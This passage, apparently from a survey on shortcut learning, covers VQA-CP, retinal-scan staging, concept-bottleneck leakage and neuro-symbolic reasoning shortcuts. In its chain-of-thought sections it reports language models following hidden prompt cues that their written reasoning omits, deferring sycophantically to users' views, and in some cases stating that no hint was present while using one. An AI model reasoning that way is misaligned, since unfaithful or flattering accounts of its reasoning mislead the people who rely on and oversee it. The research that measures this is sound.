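Ignoring answer frequencies lowered GVQA's accuracy when those frequencies stayed the same between training and testing. On the two original datasets, it scored 51.1% and 48.2%, compared with 55.9% and 52.0% for SAN.

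### A test that rewards the reverse shortcut

VQA-CP became the standard test of its kind, but *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) criticized it because the answer frequencies in its test set are roughly the inverse of those in training. A model can therefore do well by giving answers that were rare in training, which is as much a shortcut as giving the common ones.

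Teney and colleagues demonstrated this with a method that doesn't use the picture. It counts how often each answer followed each opening phrase of a question in training, inverts those frequencies, and uses them to draw an answer at random. The table compares this method with a learned model on the second version of VQA-CP. "Familiar questions" are 8,000 questions held out from the training data, so the answers that are common in training are also common there.

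| Method | Familiar questions | Test, overall | Test, yes/no | Test, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 64.7% | 38.8% | 43.0% | 44.0% |
| Same model, top answer forbidden | 30.9% | 40.6% | 82.4% | 22.3% |
| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 24.4% | 31.8% | 83.3% | 0.0% |

Random answers scored 31.8%, slightly above GVQA's 31.3%. Blocking the learned model's top answer nearly doubled its accuracy on yes/no questions but severely reduced it on familiar ones.

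Many published methods had exploited the inversion in less obvious ways. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so researchers often chose their settings by accuracy on the test set, which favours the settings that best reverse the training answers. They also checked performance on familiar questions by retraining on the original dataset. That dataset pairs each question with two pictures that have different answers, so there was little imbalance to reverse and the damage didn't show. Teney and colleagues recommended testing a single trained model on both kinds of question, and focusing on questions whose answer isn't yes, no or a number, because these are hard to guess.

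By that standard, GVQA's advantage over SAN shrinks to less than half a point. But its gain on yes/no questions probably doesn't come only from giving the opposite of the usual answer. On the second original dataset, where neither the usual answer nor its opposite helps much, GVQA beat SAN on these questions, 72.0% to 68.9%.

The problem that VQA-CP was meant to measure persists in models newer than those it was built for. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle both pictures and text, reports that large gaps remained for early transformer models such as LXMERT and UNITER. For newer vision-language models, *VTK-Bench* (2026) describes tests designed to separate causes that VQA-CP lumps together. One of them, VLind-Bench, checks that a model has the relevant common-sense knowledge and can perceive the picture before counting a wrong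 answer as reliance on language. These tests diagnose the shortcut but don't show whether a staged design would remove it.

### Diagnosing eye disease from a tissue map

GVQA's stages passed on scores from networks that were often wrong. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system with a much better intermediate output. Its first network turns a three-dimensional scan of the retina, made by optical coherence tomography, into a map that assigns every point to one of 15 classes, including healthy tissues, signs of disease and image artefacts. The second network receives only these maps and recommends one of four levels of urgency, from urgent referral to observation.

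The first network learned from 877 scans in which people had marked the tissues by hand, usually in only about three of each scan's 128 slices. The second learned from the tissue maps of 14,884 scans with known diagnoses.

The system made the wrong recommendation for 5.5% of 997 new patients, about as often as the two best of eight human experts. A network trained to make the recommendation directly from the scan also had an error rate of 5.5%. The map therefore seems to contain enough information for this decision, at least on the kind of scanner that produced the training data.

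De Fauw and colleagues then tried scanners from other manufacturers. They retrained the first network, adding a few hand-marked scans from the new machine, and left the second unchanged.

| Scanner | Scans tested | Error before retraining | Hand-marked scans added | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second type | 116 | 46.6% | 152 | 3.4% |
| Third type | 61 | 16.4% | 6 | 9.8% |

The split did not protect the system from the new scanner. The first network marked unfamiliar-looking tissue as extra layers of retina, and the second based its recommendations on these faulty maps. But the split made it possible to repair the system with little new data. Using 152 partly marked scans and no new diagnoses restored the accuracy that had originally required nearly 15,000 scans with known diagnoses. The evidence for the third scanner is weak, since errors fell only from 10 to 6.

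This was also not a test of a shortcut. The original training scans all came from one type of scanner, so the scanner couldn't predict the diagnosis. If a hospital had instead used one machine for urgent cases and another for routine checks, a network that goes straight from scan to diagnosis could learn to recognise the machine. Training wouldn't reward the first of the two networks for this, because it learns from tissues marked by hand, not from diagnoses. But if it made characteristic mistakes on scans from one machine, its maps would reveal which machine had been used, and the second network could use that to predict the diagnosis. The artefact classes in the map could also reveal the machine.

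De Fauw and colleagues note that the map may also lack information that other diagnoses require, because it gives each point only one label. They suggest adding channels, for example for inflammation, but a shortcut could enter through each added channel.

Later work shows that networks that draw such maps can take shortcuts themselves. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) found that when a correlation from training changes, a network that outlines and names objects may still draw a plausible outline but give the object the wrong name. Checking only the shapes in a tissue map would miss this error. In heart ultrasound, *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026) found that networks could identify which dataset an image came from by its cropping, framing and traces of the recording equipment. Standardising the images beforehand generally improved outlines of the left ventricle on unfamiliar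 datasets, most clearly in several cases where they had been poor. The first stage therefore needs its own test under shortcut shift, separate from the accuracy of the final diagnosis.

### Concept bottlenecks on birds with changed backgrounds

A concept bottleneck passes on a short list of named properties instead of a map. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this design on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes/no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. They compared three ways of training the two stages:

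- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts from the picture, and f learns to predict the species from the true concepts. Only at test time does f receive g's predictions.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- **Joint:** both learn at once, by minimising the error on the species plus λ times the error on the concepts.

Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds to test whether the bottleneck kept out the background. As in Waterbirds, they pasted each bird onto a new background, but in training each species had its own kind of background. They shuffled these backgrounds among the species in the test images, so robins that always appeared against the sky in training might appear on a grassy plain in the test.

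| Model | Species error, ordinary photographs | Species error, shuffled backgrounds | Concept error, shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% | 6.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% | 7.2% |

The bottleneck reduced the error on shuffled backgrounds by about 14 points, but it still misidentified almost half of the birds. The first two columns come from different images and separately trained models, so their difference isn't an exact measure of the harm from the shortcut. Much of that harm seems to have come from errors in predicting the concepts. On ordinary photographs, about 3% of the concepts were wrong, or three to four per bird, compared with about eight per bird on shuffled backgrounds.

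Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to species sharing concepts. Many species have black wings, so in training "black wings" appeared against many kinds of background, and no single one predicted it well. This explanation depends on the number of species and backgrounds. Waterbirds has only two kinds of background, and webbed feet would appear mostly over water, so the concept would be nearly as strongly correlated with the shortcut as the label is. Koh and colleagues warn against expecting an arbitrary list of concepts to make a model more robust.

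The concept labelling weakened the protection further. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) describes the now-standard procedure for this collection of bird photographs, in which a majority vote decides each concept for a whole species and every image of that species gets the same 112 labels. In TravelingBirds, each species also had its own kind of place, so a network could have predicted every concept correctly in training from the place alone. The training objective allowed this, although it was harder to learn than a direct link from place to species.

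### When the concept list contains the shortcut

More recent bottlenecks often use concepts listed by a language model, and these can include features of the background. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tested the effect of removing background concepts, using images of landbirds and waterbirds on land and water. It compared its own nonlinear design with an ordinary linear bottleneck.

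Retraining the last stage on bird concepts alone raised performance on the worst groups by 6 to 10 points for the new design and by about 13 for the linear one. Retraining it on background concepts alone lowered performance on those groups by roughly 8 to 12 points. Both results are what one would hope for from a design that lets people choose which concepts it uses.

Deleting the background concepts without retraining worked badly. In the new design, accuracy on landbirds over water rose by 40 points, but it fell by 23 points on waterbirds over land and by 53 on waterbirds over water. The linear model could no longer tell waterbirds from landbirds. A last stage that has learned to weigh bird and background concepts together is badly calibrated once the background concepts are gone, so a person who deletes a suspicious concept can't assume that the rest of the model still works.

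*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) combines removal with retraining. Its curated concept list for Waterbirds contains beak shapes and the colours and patterns of wings, breasts and backs. The list shows how much a person has to specify to define the task without the scenery.

A bottleneck doesn't protect equally against every change. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compared a standard ResNet-50 with a bottleneck version on two image collections, altering both the geometry and the content of the images. The bottleneck didn't consistently improve robustness, but it changed which alterations affected the predictions and at which stage. These alterations weren't correlated with the labels in training, so the result concerns general robustness more than robustness to shortcuts, but it is a reason not to infer one kind of robustness from the other.

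### How concept scores leak

A concept list can pass on information about the background even if none of its concepts describe the background. Most bottlenecks pass on *soft* concepts, which are scores or probabilities, instead of *hard* ones, which are yes or no. A score can encode more than whether its concept is present, and this extra information is called *leakage*.

The square of bird types and backgrounds shows how this happens. Suppose the score for "webbed feet" is

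horizontal + 0.2 × vertical,

with positive scores meaning yes. A waterbird scores 1.2 on water and 0.8 on land, and a landbird scores −0.8 on water and −1.2 on land. The sign is always right, so the concept has an accuracy of 100%. But the size of the score is above 1 only when bird and background match, so a second stage that receives the score can work out the background too. Rounding the score to yes or no removes this information.

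*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the label y that the soft concepts ĉ add to the hard concepts c:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

This measure is zero if the scores are no more useful than the yes/no answers. It counts any useful extra information in the scores, legitimate or not, including both finer detail about the bird and information about the background.

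The first clear sign of leakage came from knee X-rays. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained bottlenecks to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 using only one of ten medical concepts at a time. A single concept shouldn't be enough to predict the grade well. The table gives the typical error (root mean square), with the range across the ten concepts in the first column.

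| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

The joint bottleneck did almost as well with one concept as with ten, and much better than is possible from that concept's true value alone, so its one score must have carried other information about the grade. On the bird photographs, Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influence a prediction. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, with independent training too. They caution that these maps may not suit concept bottlenecks.

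Joint training explains part of the leakage, because it rewards g for passing on anything that helps f. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage occurs even if g learns without any knowledge of the final task. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, which made both concepts false for every image. The concepts therefore carried no information, and a model that used them should have scored 50%, but a second stage trained on the soft scores reached 69%.

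This happens because a concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no. Some digits look more like a 4 than others do, and the scores preserve those differences. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the scores as a projection of each image into a low-dimensional subspace, which keeps some of the structure of the original data whatever the concepts mean. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even concepts defined by random planes through the data leaked, and that leakage increased with the number of these concepts.

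### An incomplete list makes leakage worse

In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, the label was positive if at least two of three independent numbers were positive. The bottleneck had concepts for only two of the numbers. The signs of those two determine the label when they agree, but the label has to be guessed when they disagree, which happens half the time. This gives an AUROC of 87.5%, and a network trained on the true concept values scored exactly that. The joint bottleneck scored 99.9%. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the sign of the third number, with an AUROC of about 75%.

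This experiment shows how the two conditions are connected. If the intended concepts carry too little information for the task, joint training encodes the missing information in their scores. The training objective doesn't distinguish a missing core feature from a shortcut. On Waterbirds, a short list of bird concepts would leave some images hard to classify, and letting the score for "webbed feet" depend slightly on water in the background would reduce the training error on most of them.

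*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms of leakage. A concept's score may contain information about other concepts, or more information about the label than the true concept does. As the title suggests, leakage has defenders, and it can be useful. In the experiment with the missing number, the leaked information was correct and made the model far more accurate. Whether leakage helps under new conditions depends on whether the leaked information is a core feature or a shortcut, and we can't determine which it is from concept accuracy or from label accuracy on familiar data.

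### Remedies for leakage

Several obvious remedies fail. Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model with a missing concept an extra unlabelled unit, hoping it would learn that concept. It didn't do so reliably, and the labelled units stayed mixed. They also tried *concept whitening*, which makes the concept representations uncorrelated. They could still predict every concept from the representation of every other, partly because uncorrelated variables can be strongly dependent, as in the earlier example of a number and its square.

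Independent training prevents the second stage from learning to use leaked information, because it trains on the true concept values, which contain none. In the experiment without 4s and 5s, it would receive the same two values for every digit and could do no better than chance. On the ordinary bird photographs, independent training had a higher error than joint training, 24.0% compared with 19.9%, but on the shuffled backgrounds both had an error of 48.2%. The background must therefore have affected the independent model through wrong concept predictions, and preventing leakage would probably have helped the joint model little.

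Hard concepts block the shortcut's most direct route, but a long list of them can still carry a lot of information. 112 yes/no concepts have 2¹¹² possible combinations, more than enough to identify every background in TravelingBirds. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts captured more about images of digits than one would expect. Rounding also doesn't help when the first stage outputs "yes" for webbed feet because it has detected a lake, or when it gives the concepts wrong meanings that still lead to right answers.

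*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which requires each part of the representation to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding anything else. The paper adds a term that pushes each part to retain only information about its own concept. The term is based on the *information bottleneck*, a principle for compressing a representation while keeping the information it needs. Like the penalties described earlier, it limits dependence, but between each concept score and the input rather than between two blocks.

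Such remedies require measuring leakage, which is difficult. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposed an estimate based on information theory and tested it mainly on artificial data, where the true amount of leakage is controlled. The estimate depended on the classifier used to compute it and on the number of features and concepts.

Leakage also undermines one of the main attractions of concept bottlenecks, that a person can improve the answer by correcting a wrong concept. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that in current models, such corrections often help less than they should on inputs unlike the training data, because the leaked information remains and causes errors in the second stage. Their model, MixCEM, learns to use leaked information only when the input resembles the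 training data. It was more accurate than strong alternatives on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with and without corrections.

That rule may not stop a shortcut. In an image of a waterbird on land, the bird and the background are each familiar, and only the combination is rare. If MixCEM treats such an image as familiar, it will keep using any information about the land that has leaked into its concept scores.

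## How can a shortcut survive when the task has been split into steps?

A model can get every final answer right and still misread the intermediate concepts, if the wrong concepts lead to the same answers. In *neuro-symbolic* systems, a neural network reads concepts from the input, and a fixed rule written by people computes the answer from them. Unlike the concept bottlenecks described above, these systems usually have no labelled concepts to learn from, and training checks only the answer.

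*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses this failure, which it calls a *reasoning shortcut*. One of its examples is a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A network that reports a red light for every pedestrian still makes the car stop whenever it should. But if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance won't stop for pedestrians during one.

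Unlike the shortcuts in earlier sections, this one can arise without a correlation in the training data. The car's network can confuse pedestrians with red lights even if every combination of the two appears equally often.

### Two bits and one recogniser

The smallest example uses images of two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1. The label is their *exclusive-or*, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. One shared recogniser reads both digits, and the system knows the rule. If the recogniser always gives the same output for the same digit, it has four possible ways to read the digits:

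| Digits shown | Label | Correct reading | 0 and 1 swapped | Always 0 | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last four columns give the answer the rule computes from each reading. Two readings fit every label, the correct one and the one that swaps 0 and 1. Adding more images wouldn't help distinguish them, because the table already contains every possible pair.

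Training has no reason to prefer the correct one either. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the recogniser assigns to "this digit is a 1". The predicted probability that the label is 1 is then

p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂

Replacing each p with 1 − p leaves this expression unchanged, so both readings have the same loss. If the recogniser ends in a sigmoid output, reversing the sign of its last layer's weights and bias swaps the two readings. Every starting point that leads to the correct reading therefore has a counterpart with those signs reversed that leads to the swapped one. With the usual random starting weights, each outcome is equally likely.

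### Counting the readings that fit

The same reasoning works for any rule. Let g be the true concepts in an input, α(g) the concepts that the network reads, and β the rule. A reading fits the training labels if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in training

Marconato and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives the number of readings α that satisfy this condition. One of them is correct, and the rest are reasoning shortcuts. The theorem applies to readings that always give the same output for the same concepts, when the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label.

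If the network can learn any reading and every combination of concepts occurs in training, the count has a simple form. Let n_y be the number of combinations that have label y. The network can map each of them to any of the n_y without changing the label, so the number of readings that fit is

∏ n_y^(n_y)

with one factor for each label. A network that reads the two bits together, instead of one at a time, has 2² × 2² = 16 readings that fit, of which 15 are wrong. For the exclusive-or of three bits, the number is 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536. For the sum of two digits from 0 to 9, it is about 5 × 10⁷⁸.

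A shared recogniser removes nearly all of these wrong readings. In digit addition, an image of two 7s must give 14, and a recogniser that reads both digits in the same way can only get 14 by reading each as 7. The same applies to every other digit, so only the correct reading fits. In the three-bit case, swapping 0 and 1 changes the answer, because flipping an odd number of bits reverses the exclusive-or, so again only the correct reading is left.

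Marconato and colleagues confirmed this with three kinds of neuro-symbolic system. DeepProbLog computes the probability of each answer by summing over the concept combinations that lead to it. Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks penalise a network for violating the rule, the first using probabilities and the second using degrees of truth. For each system, the researchers collected 30 models that fitted the training labels almost perfectly. When the network processed the whole input at once, all of the three-bit models and between 83% and 100% of the digit-addition models learned a shortcut. None of the models did when the network processed each concept separately.

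The paper calls such a network disentangled, since each predicted concept depends only on its own true concept. A disentangled network can still be wrong, as the swapped reading in the two-bit example shows. With three bits and a different recogniser for each position, a network could swap 0 and 1 in any two positions and still get every label right, so four readings would fit, including the correct one. Using one recogniser for all three positions rules out these swaps.

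The theorem also assumes that everything else in an image, such as handwriting style, is independent of the concepts. An ordinary shortcut feature, such as water that always appears with webbed feet, breaks this assumption and allows further wrong readings.

### What each remedy rules out

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discussed the limits of two remedies, labelling some concepts and requiring the network to reconstruct its input. The later paper added a third, training on several tasks that use the same concepts. The counts below show how many readings fit in the two-bit example under that paper's conditions, including the correct one.

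| Training signal | One shared recogniser | Both bits read together |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 2 | 16 |
| Labels and reconstruction | 2 | 4 |
| Labels, and true bits for images of (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 4 |
| All of the above | 1 | 1 |
| Labels, and a second task: are both bits 1? | 1 | 4 |

Reconstruction requires a decoder to redraw the image from the concepts and some extra numbers for style. It rules out readings that give two different inputs the same concepts, provided the style numbers don't carry the missing information. It can't rule out the swap, because a decoder can learn to draw a 0 whenever the recogniser outputs a 1.

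Concept labels determine more directly how a network reads each bit. With a shared recogniser, a single digit labelled "1" is enough. But a network that reads both bits together can treat each combination separately, so labels for (0, 0) don't determine how it reads (1, 1).

A second task removes every reading that gets any of its answers wrong. The question "Are both bits 1?" removes the swap, because the swap reads (0, 0) as (1, 1). But "Are the bits equal?" would remove nothing, since its answer is always the opposite of the original label.

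### Remedies in practice

Marconato and colleagues tested reconstruction and concept labels on a version of digit addition called MNIST-EvenOdd. One recogniser reads both digits, but the training pairs cover only eight sums:

0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6, 4 + 8, 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9, 3 + 9

Each training sum adds a digit below 5 to a digit of 5 or more. A recogniser that reads every low digit as five too high and every high digit as five too low still gets all the training sums right. For example, it reads 3 + 9 as 8 + 4, which is also 12. But it reads a new pair such as 1 + 2 as 6 + 7 and answers 13.

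Solving the eight equations gives six possible readings of the even digits and six of the odd ones, or 36 in total (the paper counts 49). The reading that is always five off assigns a different value to every digit, so reconstruction can't exclude it. In theory, labels for the digits 4 and 9 would be enough to exclude every wrong reading. If the recogniser reads 4 correctly, it must also read 6 and 8 correctly to satisfy the sums, and then 0 and 2. Reading 9 correctly fixes the other odd digits in the same way.

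The next table gives each system's F1 score for digit recognition, averaged over digits, on a scale from 0 to 100. The entropy term rewards a network for using all ten digit values about equally often.

| Added to training on sums | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
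| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels for 4 and 9, entropy term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without a remedy, the systems misread almost every digit, although their F1 scores on the sums were between 85 and 99. Random guessing would get about 10% of the digits right, so digit accuracy near zero means that the systems had learned consistently wrong readings.

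On their own, the labels for 4 and 9 helped much less than they could in theory. Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1 on the sums but only 0.2 on the digits, so they must have misread even the two labelled digits. The theorem applies to solutions that fully minimise the loss, and training can stop without reaching one. Semantic Loss has a further weakness here, because a separate trained layer predicts the sum and can compensate for misread digits.

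Adding a second task worked better in another experiment, where the only training pairs were (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). Two ways of reading the digits fit the sums of these pairs. The wrong one reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4, but it fails on products because it turns 1 × 3 into 0 × 4. Products alone allow any reading of 2, since 2 appears only with 0. Systems trained on sums alone had a digit score of about 0, and those trained on products alone scored between 38 and 78. Training on both raised all three systems to at least 98.

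Driving scenes were harder. In BDD-OIA, a dataset of images from real cars, a system has to choose actions such as "stop" or "turn left" using 21 concepts. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. The concept labels were unreliable for left turns because annotators often marked the necessary concepts as absent.

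### Checking a task before training

Shortcuts of this kind depend on the rule and the training data, so researchers can look for them before training a network. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) released countrss, which uses automated reasoning to count the readings that fit the rule and the data. It is part of rsbench, a collection that also contains tasks with known shortcuts, measures of concept quality, and generators for test data unlike the training data.

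The tasks in rsbench include arithmetic with handwritten digits, random logical formulas, patterns of coloured shapes, and real and simulated driving. Some have shortcuts only because the training data lacks some combinations. Others have ambiguous rules, so their shortcuts remain even when the training data is complete. Bortolotti and colleagues also use the suite to test concept bottlenecks and ordinary networks. They conclude that both neural and neuro-symbolic models are still far from learning good concepts reliably, and that labelling the concepts is the only general remedy certain to work.

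Later theory connects ambiguous rules to symmetry. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the search for readings as a constraint satisfaction problem, where the goal is to find assignments that meet a set of conditions. If all the conditions still hold after two concepts are swapped, the labels can't distinguish those concepts. Exclusive-or gives the same output when 0 and 1 are swapped in its inputs, and the driving rule gives the same output when pedestrians and red lights are swapped.

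The survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains that switching to a different neuro-symbolic design doesn't avoid the problem, because all designs that apply the same rule correctly have the same deterministic shortcuts. It describes finding effective remedies that don't need expensive labelling as an open problem. It also notes that reasoning shortcuts are harmless if you only need accurate answers under the same rule and on the same kind of data. They cause harm when you reuse the concepts, trust them as explanations, or rely on a formal proof about them. For example, a proof that a car always stops when "pedestrian" is true doesn't guarantee that it stops for pedestrians if the network doesn't set "pedestrian" to true for them.

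If the data can't determine the right reading, a model could at least be uncertain about it. The survey covers methods for this, but many systems can't represent the necessary uncertainty. For an image of (0, 1), a model that gives equal probability to the correct and the swapped reading puts 50% on (0, 1) and 50% on (1, 0), and both pairs give the label 1. DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss predict each bit independently, so at 50% per bit they would put 25% on each of the four pairs. They would then get the label right only half the time, so they can predict it well only by using a single reading.

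### Cues in a language model's prompt

A language model can also split a task into steps by writing out its reasoning before it answers, a technique called *chain of thought*. The steps are in ordinary language, so a person can check them, but a cue in the prompt can influence every step without appearing in any of them.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether a model can use a shortcut that its written reasoning leaves out. They added a cue to the prompt that was unrelated to the correct answer. In one test, the prompt contained several solved multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always "A". In another, the user suggested an answer. If the model then chose the suggested option on questions it would otherwise have got right, and its reasoning didn't mention the suggestion, the written steps were an incomplete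 account of how it reached its answer. With the "always A" cue, accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points even when the model reasoned step by step.

Both cues resemble shortcut features, although the model picks up the first from its prompt rather than from training. The drop in accuracy measures how much the model uses the cue, not whether its reasoning mentions it.

### Answering sub-questions in separate contexts

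Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether splitting a question into sub-questions reduces the influence of such cues. They compared three methods. In ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons freely in one context, meaning one continuous stretch of text that it receives as input. *Chain-of-thought decomposition* also uses one context, but the model writes its reasoning as a series of sub-questions and answers. *Factored decomposition* uses separate contexts:

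1. The model receives the original question and writes a list of sub-questions, some of which may refer to the answers to others.
2. It answers each sub-question that is ready in a new context, without the original question.
3. It uses these answers to update the list, and repeats the process until it has enough information.
4. It receives the original question again, together with all the sub-questions and their answers, and chooses a final answer.

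One example question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The model split it into two sub-questions about when each band formed, and got the answers 1996 and 2004. If a user had added "I think the answer is no" to the original question, that remark would not have been in the context where the model answered "When was the band The Shins formed?"

As in the staged systems of the previous section, the cue can affect the answer to a sub-question only through what the sub-question contains. This limits the cue's influence only in step 2. In steps 1 and 4, the model receives the original question with the cue, so the cue can still affect which sub-questions it generates and whether it follows their answers.

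Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested a model with the same base as Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, on 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests. The table includes a version where the model saw solved examples but wrote no reasoning.

| Measure | No reasoning | Chain of thought | Decomposition, one context | Decomposition, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a cue | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
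| Change when examples always have answer "A" | −7.1 | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| Change when user suggests a wrong answer | −16.6 | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Answers that change after a mistake in the reasoning | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |

The model was more vulnerable to a suggested answer when it wrote sub-questions in the same context as the suggestion than when it used chain of thought. Using separate contexts reduced the drop to less than half that of chain of thought. As with the staged system for questions about pictures, the benefit came from what each step received, not just from dividing the task into steps.

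The "always A" cue had little effect on any method with reasoning, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues suspect that the gain for separate contexts is noise. They removed questions whose correct answer was "A", which left only half of the questions in the two tests with two options. The result therefore can't be used to rank the three methods.

Separate contexts lower accuracy by about four points when there is no cue. The model sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, and repeating it still produced no useful answer. This is the sufficiency problem again, because isolation can remove necessary context along with the cue.

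When the user suggests a wrong answer, accuracy is roughly 73% with separate contexts and 65% with chain of thought, calculated by subtracting the drops from the baseline accuracies. On these figures, separate contexts would be more accurate overall only if users suggested a wrong answer on more than about a third of questions. This estimate leaves out correct suggestions, which would probably help chain of thought more.

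### Does the model follow its own steps?

The last two rows of the table measure how much the final answer depends on the written reasoning. For the first, Radhakrishnan and colleagues had the model insert a mistake into one step, continue from there, and answer the question again. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the reasoning. For the second, they cut the reasoning short at different points. A higher score means the model needed more of its reasoning to reach the same answer.

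Both decomposition methods did better than chain of thought after a mistake was inserted into the reasoning, but even with separate contexts, only about a third of answers changed. More than two-thirds of the altered samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer.

A model can follow its reasoning steps and still be influenced by the shortcut cue. When a model split a question into parts and answered them all in one context, its final answers depended on the reasoning much more than with chain of thought, but a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy more. This can happen when the cue distorts the sub-answers and the model then bases its final answer on them.

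Separate contexts can also block a cue by accident. In another test, users described their own views before asking about philosophy, politics or language technology. An unbiased model would have disagreed with them half the time. The model disagreed in 4.7% of cases with chain of thought, 5.2% with decomposition in one context and 14.7% with separate contexts. It openly discussed the user's views in its reasoning, so the cue was not hidden. Radhakrishnan and colleagues think that separate contexts helped mainly because the model failed to convey those views in its sub-questions. They therefore don't count this result as evidence of more faithful reasoning. The method does seem to have reduced the model's use of the cue, though the model still agreed with the user in about 85% of cases.

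These experiments changed only the prompts. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest training models to decompose questions better. If that training rewarded only correct final answers, the condition for reasoning shortcuts would also apply to the sub-answers, because wrong sub-answers that led to the right final answer would earn the same reward as correct ones.

### Newer reasoning models

The problem has persisted in models trained to reason at length. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes hidden-cue tests extended to these models. Some models' outputs stated that a question contained no hint, even though the models used the hint in their answers.

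Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This matters for judging whether the written steps are a good explanation. It matters less for shortcuts, because if an irrelevant hint changes the answer, the answer depends on that hint whether or not the steps mention it.

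It is an open question whether the 2023 ordering still holds for reasoning models. Hidden-cue tests on a single chain of thought show that the cue can still affect the answer, but they don't measure how much separate contexts would help. With any model, a cue that is absent from a context can't affect the answer written there, but the size of the benefit depends on the model. A newer model might write clearer sub-questions and lose less accuracy, or it might resist a suggested answer better in a single context and gain less from separate contexts.

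## Do subspace methods work in language models and reward models?

Subspace methods have reduced language models' reliance on shortcuts, by a lot in some experiments. The evidence is more limited than for image classifiers, because most of it comes from small models and from shortcuts that the researchers planted or already knew about.

### The angle between task and shortcut

If a model's direction for the shortcut points almost the same way as its direction for the task, a classifier that follows one will also respond to the other. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, a student workshop paper, proposed the angle between the two as a warning sign. Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, as classifiers (fine-tuning is further training on a specific task). There were three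 shortcuts:

- In a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case.
- In the same test, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:".
- In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the two sentences shared more words when the answer was yes.

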